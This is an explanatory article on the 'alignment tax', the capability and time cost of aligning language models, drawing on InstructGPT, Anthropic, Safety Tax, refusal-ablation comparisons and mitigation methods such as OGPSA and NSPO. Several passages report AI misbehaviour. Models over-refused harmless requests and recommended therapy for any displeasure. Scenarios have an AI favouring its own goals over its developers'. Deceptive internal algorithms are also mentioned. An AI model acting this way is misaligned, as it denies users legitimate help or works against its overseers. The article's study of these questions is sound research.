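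Christiano further divided the work of reducing the tax into two approaches. Researchers can advance algorithms that are already easy to align, so that they catch up with the rest, or find ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. As an example of the first approach, he suggested that someone who thinks an AI with interpretable beliefs would be easier to align than a black box could lower the tax by making interpretable systems more competitive. Muehlhauser had recommended much the same investment in a 2013 discussion of transparency. RLHF is an example of the second approach, since developers start with an ordinary language model and try to change how it behaves.

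People who talk about paying or reducing the tax assume that it lies between the Alignment Forum's extremes of "No Tax" and "Max Tax". A summary of the entry from October 2022 calls the worst case a "prohibitive" tax, but a tax can be prohibitive long before it destroys all performance. For example, if an aligned system works perfectly but arrives three years after an unaligned competitor, its developers may never get the chance to use it.

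Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic than his figure of 50% suggests. In *AGI Ruin*, he says it is "too difficult" to get a significant chance, by any strategy, that anyone survives the arrival of AGI, though he doesn't think it is impossible in principle. On this view, nobody knows how to build an aligned system, so a developer couldn't build one even by spending twice as much.

### From months to test scores

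In 2017 nobody could check Yudkowsky's estimate, because neither of his projects existed. Researchers could later test language models before and after alignment training. Wiktionary's quotations show how quickly the usage changed. In December 2021 Anthropic researchers reported that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes". Three months later, OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it would encourage people to use unaligned models that were more capable at certain tasks.

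The OpenAI researchers still shared the original worry about competition, but they used "tax" to mean a loss of performance. Wiktionary's definition covers only a reduction in an AI's capabilities. The Alignment Forum's entry, last edited in December 2024, keeps the broader meaning. A plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, also uses the term for more than lower test scores. ARC's researchers hope to describe the algorithms inside a model during training, detect deceptive ones and train the model to avoid them, with "a manageable alignment tax".

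The two meanings can give opposite answers. Suppose that two companies would each need 12 months to build a model without any alignment work:

| | Alignment work | Extra time | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Inspections, monitoring and human approval | 6 months (50%) | 0 |
| Company B | Brief safety training | 1 week (2%) | −3 points |

By Yudkowsky's measure, Company A has a large alignment tax and Company B has almost none. By the measure based on test scores, Company A has no tax and Company B has a tax of 3 points. The table also doesn't show how safe either model is. Company B's training might have taught its model only to refuse a few obvious requests, in which case the 3 points would not be an alignment tax in Christiano's sense.

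Other researchers can check a test score by repeating the measurement, which they can't do with a guess about two imaginary projects. But test scores don't reflect most of the burdens on Yudkowsky's list. A benchmark score doesn't fall when a company refuses to rent outside computers, waits for human approval or stops work to investigate a strange result. It might fall if the company replaces an opaque component with a readable one that predicts less well. Even then, researchers could measure the drop only by comparing the system with a version that has the opaque component, and a company that rejected that design at the start would never have trained one.

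## Does aligning a language model make it less capable?

Alignment training has lowered the test scores of some language models and raised those of others. In Anthropic's experiments from 2021 and 2022, small models usually lost points, while the largest lost little or gained. Even the largest version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, also from 2022, lost points on several tests, but a change to its training recovered many of the lost points. In 2025, researchers trained a finished reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, and its average score fell by 7 or 31 percentage points, depending on the training data. These results differ in large part because researchers started from different models, trained them in different ways and counted different things as capability.

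### A prompt instead of training

The earliest of these experiments relied mainly on a prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, researchers at Anthropic placed a 4,600-word text before each request. The text contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the model tended to continue in the same manner. The researchers tested this on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns during training.

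Researchers can isolate the effect of a prompt by running the same model with and without it. On two tests of writing Python programs, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The researchers thought the long prompt confused the small models. On Lambada, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more.

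The prompt made the models better aligned by the researchers' measures. It helped them choose the better response across about 200 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it made their text less toxic. But it was a mild intervention, and the researchers warned that stronger ones might reduce capability more.

The prompt also took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models could read at a time. To free that space, the researchers trained a version of each model to behave as though the prompt were there. People who compared the two versions chose the one with the real prompt about 53% of the time.

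### The points InstructGPT lost

OpenAI's InstructGPT was a much stronger test, because RLHF changes the model itself. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 with RLHF, using the judgements of about 40 contractors. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. It recovered many of the lost points when the researchers mixed some text of the kind GPT-3 was originally trained on into the RLHF stage.

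The table shows scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. In DROP and SQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible continuation of a description. Each score is out of 100, but the tests use different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with original text mixed in |
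|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

When the prompt included worked examples, the mixed training recovered most of the lost performance on every test, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Without examples, its DROP score was still little more than half of GPT-3's.

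One possible reason is that DROP rewards short answers. In a sample question, a passage lists the age groups in a city, and the model has to say which had the second most people. The expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is correct, but DROP scores word overlap, so it would get only about half marks.

The version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations fits this explanation. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 15.8 on DROP, more than 40% below GPT-3. With a few examples, which also showed the expected answer format, it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3. The fine-tuning seems to have preserved its skill.

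On requests from OpenAI's customers, however, contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a prompt that helped it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT about 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

The public tests covered only a small part of what these customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their requests, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained two other versions of GPT-3, each on a large collection of public language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to each version in almost four out of five comparisons. RLHF therefore made GPT-3 more capable, if capability means doing what customers ask.

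Some gains are hard to classify as alignment or capability. In tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The improvement could count as greater honesty or greater skill, and a researcher who counts it as alignment will find a larger tax than one who counts it as capability.

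InstructGPT was trained mostly to follow instructions, and the contractors prioritized helpfulness over avoiding harm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much teaching a model to refuse requests reduces its capabilities.

### An alignment bonus for large models

Anthropic's next experiment included harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of human judgements. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so that RLHF could train the model to avoid such replies.

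The researchers then compared the trained models with the original language models on tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. The smaller models suffered what they called "severe" alignment taxes. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did about as well after RLHF as before when the questions came with worked examples. Without examples, they did better after RLHF, except on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models that had already had extra training on code, although the feedback contained no code.

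Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models and answered with an "almost-categorical no". Alignment training probably raised scores by helping the models interpret the questions, since the gain disappeared once worked examples made the task clear. The researchers suggested that programming scores rose because the models had become better at following instructions.

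The difference between small and large models is less certain than the main result suggests. The crowdworkers had mostly talked to models with 52 billion parameters, so the small models were trained on conversations unlike those they would have produced. The researchers also listed the possible answers in each multiple-choice question, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Still, the 2021 prompt had a similar effect on programming tests, so it is less likely that the pattern came only from the feedback data.

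The multiple-choice tests also missed one of the worst effects of the training. Early in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and earns a high score for harmlessness, so the training had favored harmlessness too heavily over helpfulness. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

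### Safety training on a finished reasoning model

The 2021 and 2022 experiments used models that did not write out long chains of thought. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects models that have already been trained to reason. They mainly used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary Qwen assistant.

They trained the reasoning model for five rounds on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, put the same short piece of reasoning before each refusal. The other, a sample from the SafeChain dataset, used long reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three reasoning tests and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

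| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Learning to reason had made the model much less safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other studies with the same finding, including one on models that process images as well as text. DirectRefusal then removed almost all of the harmful answers but left the model with lower reasoning scores than the ordinary assistant. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores much less, but it also removed far fewer of the harmful answers.

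Part of the evidence for the smaller loss, the one after SafeChain, comes from a very short test. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% means three fewer correct answers. The MATH500 result is stronger evidence, since a fall of 4.2 points on 500 problems means 21 fewer. The losses after DirectRefusal are too large to be due to chance on any of the three tests.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen assistant. DirectRefusal again lowered the scores of both by about 15 points. The results for SafeChain varied more:

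- DeepSeek's model lost only 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.
- A model called LIMO lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

LIMO became worse at reasoning with no measured gain in safety, so its loss was not a trade-off for safety. The DeepSeek model may have lost so little reasoning ability because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model and therefore resembled its own.

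Huang and colleagues write that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence better supports the view that the alignment tax comes from how models are trained than the view that it is unavoidable. They trained the models only to imitate 1,000 refusals. DeepSeek reports that it used a later stage of reinforcement learning to make its R1 model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. An earlier study of SafeChain found better scores on some reasoning tests.

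### Compared with which model?

Huang and colleagues' results also show how much the answer depends on the baseline. The model trained on SafeChain scored 7.1 points below the reasoning model it came from, which is a tax, but 15.5 points above the ordinary Qwen assistant. A researcher who used the Qwen assistant as the baseline would report a large bonus, which would really be due to the reasoning training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, avoids this confusion by using the reasoning model before safety training as its baseline.

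Bai and colleagues used a raw language model as their baseline, so their result combined the effects of training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness. Suppose a raw model scores 60, helpfulness training raises its score to 66, and harmlessness training then lowers it to 64. Alignment as a whole gives a bonus of 4 points over the raw model, even though harmlessness training imposes a tax of 2 points on the helpful model.

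Either comparison can be right, depending on the question. Someone choosing between a raw model and a finished assistant needs to know the overall effect. A developer deciding whether to include safety training already plans to make the model helpful, and so needs the second comparison. So does anyone worried about competitors that skip safety training but still make their models helpful.

The ideal baseline for that purpose is a model with all the same training except the safety training. Companies that make these "helpful-only" models do not release them, according to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026). Even these models might not be a clean baseline, because developers usually build them to test attacks and may not have removed every trace of safety training.

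As a substitute, Yoon and colleagues therefore used versions of four released models from which the tendency to refuse had been removed. Removing it involves comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finding a pattern associated with refusing, and adjusting the model's weights so that it can no longer produce that pattern. This requires no further training, so the altered model learns nothing new that could distort the comparison. But it can still damage other abilities, and any damage makes the safety-trained model look better than it should.

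### Refusals and thinner answers

Reasoning tests contain almost nothing that would make a model refuse. They can reveal forgotten mathematics, but not whether the model has become unhelpful with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A standard example is "how do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Yoon and colleagues used 300 such requests from three collections, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the original model or the altered one gave the more helpful reply. Their measure is

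safety cost = share of comparisons won by the model without safety training

If the two models were equally helpful, the cost would be about 50%.

In the collection with requests closest to the borderline, the difference in reply quality mostly followed the number of refusals. In the other two, the original and altered models refused about equally often, but their replies still differed in quality. When neither model refused, the judge most often preferred the reply with more practical steps or wider coverage. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of the difference.

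It is debatable whether a wrongly refused request is lost capability. A user who asks how to stop a program and is refused gets no help, so for that user the model has become worse. But the model still contains the answer, because it can give one after someone removes its tendency to refuse, without further training on computing. The mathematics errors made by Huang and colleagues' model are a different kind of loss, because that model answered the questions rather than refusing them.

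Refusing a truly harmful request should not count as a loss of capability, because the developer wanted the refusal. But it is not always obvious which requests are harmful. Huang and colleagues include a request for a Spanish swear word among their examples of "harmful" questions. The reasoning model reasoned at length and gave the right word, which they treat as a safety failure. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong. Someone who considers the question harmless, such as a language teacher, might say the training made the model less capable without making it safer.

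### The cost in six languages

To test whether the alignment tax is the same for users of different languages, Yoon and colleagues translated the 300 requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They report in their summary that the tax is "consistently" higher for users of languages other than English, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows how much higher the average tax was in the five other languages than in English. Since a longer reply can seem more helpful, the last column includes only pairs of replies of similar length.

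| Model | Extra cost outside English, all replies | Extra cost outside English, replies of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 points | +8.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 points | −5.9 points |

Two models had a clearly higher alignment tax outside English, one showed almost no difference, and one, Qwen3, had a higher tax in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that often had little effect in other languages. A low alignment tax can therefore be a sign of weak safety training, because a model that doesn't identify a request as sensitive is unlikely to reply cautiously but will also give more harmful replies.

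The extra penalty in the first two models appeared mostly on borderline requests. On 300 ordinary requests that should not trigger caution, it fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to about zero for Qwen2.5. This makes it unlikely, at least for Qwen2.5, that removing the tendency to refuse simply damaged some languages more than others.

The study's evidence on the size of the cost is less convincing. In a check on three of the models, the judge preferred the safety-trained version about 68% of the time in English and 56–64% of the time in Chinese, Korean and Thai. The cost was therefore below 50% in all four languages, and the safety-trained version was more helpful on average, even on requests that tend to provoke wrongful refusals. Either safety training had not made these models less helpful overall, or removing the tendency to refuse had made the altered versions worse.

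To get a baseline that did not depend on this procedure, Yoon and colleagues trained two small models themselves. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter base model and learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One also trained on 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The researchers mixed each model's examples together instead of training in stages.

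In English, the judge preferred the model without safety training in 57.9% of comparisons. This comparison was fairly clean and showed a modest loss from safety training. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, the judge preferred the model without safety training only 41.6% of the time on average. The researchers left out Korean because the small models wrote it too badly.

The result in the other languages is harder to interpret. The additional ordinary examples covered six languages, so they should have helped the model without safety training outside English, yet it lost more often there. The safety examples may have taught the other model something useful besides refusing. Both models were much smaller than those in the main test and came from the Qwen3 family, the only one in which the drop in capability was larger in English.

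Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked about 100 of the judge's decisions in each language. When a speaker and the judge both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88–93% of the time. So the judge is fairly reliable at picking the more helpful reply, but its decisions don't measure how much the difference would matter to a user.

### Why the most advanced models are hard to test

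Yoon and colleagues' method requires a model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model. They can test the finished system, but its score alone does not show how well it would have scored without safety training. Only the developer can compare versions from before and after each training stage. Even the developer may struggle to separate the effects of safety training from those of reasoning training if, like DeepSeek, it does both at the same time.

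Comparing finished models from different companies does not isolate the effect of alignment. If one company's model refuses more harmful requests than another's and scores 3 points lower in mathematics, the second company may simply have used more computing power or better data. The safety results may not be comparable either. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* covers 373 studies and notes that companies use different attacks, numbers of attempts and judges. In the sources it reviewed, it found no single broad safety test that researchers had applied consistently to the leading models.

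Many capability tests are also now too easy for the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the top models well. If a model gets 95% of 500 questions right, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1 point. An alignment tax of 1 point would be almost impossible to detect on a single test of that size, though it could still matter to a company whose customers use the model millions of times. The survey also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

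Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the large losses in Huang and colleagues' experiment, or the bonus that Bai and colleagues found, apply to the most advanced commercial models. Both teams knew exactly which training they had added, and outsiders don't have that information about closed models.

### The cost in time

Alignment can also delay a model without lowering its scores. For the largest InstructGPT model, the final training runs, including training on the demonstrations, used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. That figure leaves out the contractors' work, the researchers' time and the experiments that came first, which is why the earlier guess for the whole project was higher, at 5–20%.

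Developers can sometimes preserve more of a model's capability by accepting longer training or less safety. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on into RLHF, they recovered many of the lost points but doubled the training time for that stage. Huang and colleagues trained on DirectRefusal in 10 minutes with eight powerful processors, while SafeChain took 15 minutes because its examples were longer. DirectRefusal did far more damage to the model's reasoning but left far fewer harmful answers.

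None of these figures includes the time a developer might lose by stopping work because a model seems unsafe. Suppose a company halts training for a month after a model misbehaves and uses the month to improve its monitoring, so the project takes 13 months instead of 12. The extra month is part of the alignment tax if a reckless competitor could have skipped the pause and produced an equally good model in 12 months, but not if the competitor would have had to fix the same fault.

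The length of the halt is also not evidence of how well the finished model will perform. The company might resume where it stopped and reach the same scores as it would have without the halt. If it decides not to release the model, a safe version might be less capable or need more time, or nobody at the company might know how to make one. Finding out which explanation is right would require comparing what the company builds next with the model it held back.

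A delay of one month in 12 is about 8%, far below the 50% Yudkowsky expected for a project of that length. But his figure covered everything a careful team would do from start to finish, while a publicly announced halt would not include months of inspection and testing that a company had planned from the beginning.

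## What causes the alignment tax, and can it be removed?

Some researchers think the alignment tax arises because safety training changes weights that earlier skills depend on, making the model forget those skills. If so, better training could prevent the loss. Others think safety and certain skills conflict inside the model, so some of the tax would remain even with the best training. Several teams have greatly reduced the tax in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and one team almost eliminated it for one model on seven general tests. Much of the tax in these models was therefore avoidable, but some of it may be permanent.

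### Forgetting

A neural network often loses old skills when it trains on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model can translate French and then trains only on refusing harmful requests. Both tasks use many of the same weights, and nothing in the new training penalises bad translations, so each update may make them a little worse.

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting with the usual formula for the alignment tax, which subtracts the score after alignment from the score before it. The paper averages this difference over general tests that don't overlap with the alignment data. The average can hide a large loss on one test. If three scores change from 70, 50 and 30 to 71, 46 and 30, the average falls by only 1 point, although the second score falls by 4.

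A model's score can fall after alignment training because it has forgotten a skill, refuses the question, or answers in the wrong format. The cause can't be identified from the difference in scores alone. To help identify it, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests adding a few worked examples to the prompt. If the score recovers, as it did on DROP for GPT-3 trained on demonstrations, the training had only suppressed the skill. If even many examples don't help, the model has probably forgotten it.

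Flaws in the training data may also contribute. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024) reports that knowledge and reasoning scores tend to fall late in instruction tuning, and suggests that biases in the data are probably one cause. It proposes splitting the data into portions, training a separate model on each, and merging the models. If biased data cause the decline, developers can reduce the tax without resolving any deeper conflict between alignment and capability.

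Training may be able to change a model's safety without disturbing its other skills. *EvalSafetyGap* describes studies that traced refusals to small, specific components in particular models, and reviews evidence that some post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge or reasoning. But refusing is only one part of safety, and these studies don't show that the rest is equally separate from the model's other skills.

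### Averaging the old and new weights

One way to limit forgetting is to undo part of the training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it to follow instructions and then used a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model wrote several replies to each prompt, a reward model chose the best, and the language model trained on the chosen replies. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

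The researchers then averaged each weight's values from before and after RLHF:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

If a weight was 0.40 before RLHF and 0.60 after it, setting α to 0.5 gives 0.50. They tried different values of α to trace the trade-off between reward and test scores. Averaging did better than nearly all the other methods they tried, such as stopping training early or penalising large changes to the weights. They also tried mixing pretraining text into RLHF, much as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. Even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, this did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks.

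All the basic remedies, including averaging, also reduced the reward. Lin and colleagues assumed that the tax was a forgetting problem and did not test whether safety and skill conflicted. But they found that averaging only the lower layers of the network improved both the reward and the test scores. Ordinary RLHF had therefore left the model inside the Pareto frontier, and part of the drop in test scores had not improved alignment. Lin and colleagues used this finding to choose a different α for each group of layers, and later extended the method to Mistral-7B.

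### Removing the part of an update that does damage

Uniform averaging shrinks every change by the same proportion, whether or not that change harms other skills. Some newer methods instead remove the part of each safety update that would disturb general skills.

As an invented example, suppose a model has only two weights. The fastest way to make it safer is to raise the first weight by 2 and the second by 1, an update of (2, 1). Errors on general tasks rise fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. To find how far the update moves in that direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

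2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The method subtracts that much of the harmful direction from the update:

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

This operation is called projection. The new update is at right angles to the harmful direction, so a small enough step leaves general errors almost unchanged, much as someone can walk along a hillside without going up or down. The step still makes the model safer, but its immediate gain is only a fifth of the original update's.

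*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* introduces a method of this kind called OGPSA, short for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment. Because a real model has billions of weights and many skills to protect, OGPSA uses a small set of examples for each chosen skill. It calculates the direction in which errors on those examples would rise fastest, then removes the safety update's movement along all of these directions. In one set of tests, 100 to 200 examples per skill were enough. The directions shift as the model learns, so OGPSA recalculates them every few steps.

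The researchers tested OGPSA on two assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each on demonstrations of safe behaviour and then on preferences between responses. They also tested weight averaging, which gives an outside check on Lin and colleagues' method. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures instruction following, and MMLU measures general knowledge. Higher scores are better on all four.

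| Model and test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With averaging | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 97.1 |
| Qwen, WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 70.6 |
| Llama, StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama, WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 36.0 | 45.8 |
| Llama, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 62.1 | 57.7 |
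| Llama, MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 70.0 |

On Qwen, OGPSA almost eliminated the loss in instruction-following while keeping nearly all of the safety gain, but the model's MMLU score fell further than it did with ordinary safety training. On Llama, OGPSA recovered about 60% of the lost IFEval points but lost almost a third of the safety gain on WildChat. Averaging recovered more of the IFEval points but lost more of the safety gain.

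The researchers summarise their ten tests with an "average gain", which OGPSA raised from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. They rightly warn against relying on this number alone. It averages the percentage change on each test, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen scored 3.3% before safety training, 0.5% after ordinary training and 3.0% with OGPSA. This test accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which OGPSA improved Qwen's average. Without SimpleQA, Llama's average would have fallen slightly instead of rising.

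OGPSA protects only the skills that developers choose. When the researchers protected only helpfulness in a test on Qwen, the model scored 1.9% on SimpleQA. Protecting only truthfulness raised the score to 3.2% but made instruction-following worse. The researchers don't claim that interference between updates explains the whole alignment tax. OGPSA also lengthened training on demonstrations from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so part of the tax remains as extra computing time instead of lost performance.

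### Leaving general inputs unchanged

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use a related method, NSPO, in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. NSPO preserves how each layer processes general tasks, instead of protecting skills through their error rates.

Suppose one unit in a network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Every general task reaches this unit as a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). If training changes the weights by (0.8, −0.6), the unit's output for an input of (0.6, 0.8) changes by

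0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

General tasks are therefore unaffected. But the output for a harmful request that arrives as (1, 0) changes by 0.8, so the model can learn to treat that request differently. If harmful requests also arrived as multiples of (0.6, 0.8), safety and capability would conflict, because the unit could not change its response to harmful requests without changing its response to general tasks.

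Niu and colleagues used 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and programming to find out which input directions general tasks use. These tasks use almost every direction at least a little, so NSPO allows changes along the ones they barely use, and therefore protects general abilities only approximately.

The researchers trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with NSPO and gave both models seven safety tests and seven general tests. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 7.5% to 0.2% and Qwen's from 13.8% to 0.5%. None of Qwen's general scores fell by more than 0.04 points. Llama lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, but no more than about 0.7 on any other general test.

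However, Niu and colleagues also found signs of a trade-off. When they increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their general skills but became less safe, because more examples rule out more of the directions in which safety training can change the model. *SAVeR²*, which applies projection to reasoning models, likewise notes that projection removes much of the safety update when safety and reasoning strongly conflict.

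### Adding alignment data to pretraining

If later training overwrites earlier skills, developers could try teaching alignment and general skills together from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers generated research papers, news articles, science fiction and other documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. They then trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same text plus these documents, which made up about 1% of the second model's training data.

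To measure alignment, the researchers gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor has to choose between its developers' goals and its own. The extra documents lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios from sources the researchers had not used to write the documents. Both models then had the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model.

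The researchers call the effect on general capabilities "marginal". The average score across seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when they added the documents throughout training, and to 47% when they added a smaller number near the end. Adding them throughout lowered some scores by much more than the average, from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy (school science questions) and from 66% to 55% on PIQA (common sense about physical objects).

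Safety training overwriting finished skills can't easily explain these losses, since the model learned from both kinds of text together. The losses also don't show that alignment and capability conflict. The developers of the ordinary text had selected it partly to raise scores on several of these tests, so adding almost any other material might have lowered them. The researchers also trained only one model of each type, because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

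### Young's geometric theory

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a mathematical account of how safety and capability could conflict. Each layer of a model represents text as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving the model's representations in a particular direction in this space makes it safer. Each skill also has a direction, in which its score rises fastest. Together, the skills' directions make up the capability subspace, which is a line for one skill and usually a plane for two.

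Young defines the alignment tax rate, τ, by drawing a safety arrow of length 1 and projecting it onto the capability subspace:

τ = (length of the projection)²

With a single skill, the length of the projection is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ignoring any minus sign. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the tax rate is 0.5², or 0.25. The rate is 0.75 at 30 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees.

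The rate is not the number of points a model will lose. The loss also depends on how far training moves the representations, and Young sets a limit on this distance, B. Such a limit is realistic because RLHF usually penalises a model for straying too far from its starting point. For a single skill, he derives this frontier:

greatest safety gain = skill change × cos(angle) + sin(angle) × √(B² − skill change²)

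The table shows some results when B is 1, so the largest possible safety gain is also 1.

| Angle | Tax rate | Greatest safety gain with the skill unchanged | Skill change when the safety gain is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.50 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.87 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.87 |

Under Young's formula, safety and a skill point partly the same way at angles below 90 degrees, such as 30 or 60, so the largest safety gain also improves the skill. Only angles above 90 degrees produce a loss. This contradicts Young's description of small angles as the hard case, in which almost every safety gain reduces capability. The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees because the formula squares the projection. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and a skill are linked, but not whether they help or hurt each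 other. Young does allow for a "negative tax", where improving a skill also improves safety.

Even where there is a conflict, some safety may be free. With the skill unchanged, the greatest safety gain is

B × √(1 − τ)

At a tax rate of 0.75, this is half of the largest possible gain. Only a rate of 1 makes it impossible to improve safety without losing some of the skill. Each further gain in safety requires giving up more of the skill than the last. At 120 degrees, for example, giving up 0.2 of the skill raises the safety gain from 0.87 to 0.95, but reaching 1 means giving up another 0.3.

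Young's theory makes the simplifying assumption that models represent safety and skills as straight directions, and he cites studies that support this for simple concepts such as refusal. The theory applies only to small changes, since the directions may turn as the model moves further from its starting point. It also describes average behaviour, and Young expects a higher tax for models that must resist deliberate attacks. The theory takes the safety direction as given. If that direction only represents refusing certain phrases, a low tax rate is little evidence that a model can be made truly safe without losing much skill.

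### Larger models

Young divides the tax rate into two parts:

tax rate = permanent overlap + overlap from limited space

The permanent part of the tax comes from the tasks themselves. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both require predicting what readers believe and how they will react. Useful knowledge of chemistry may also help someone make a dangerous compound. Young argues that a larger model would not separate skills like these, because they draw on the same knowledge.

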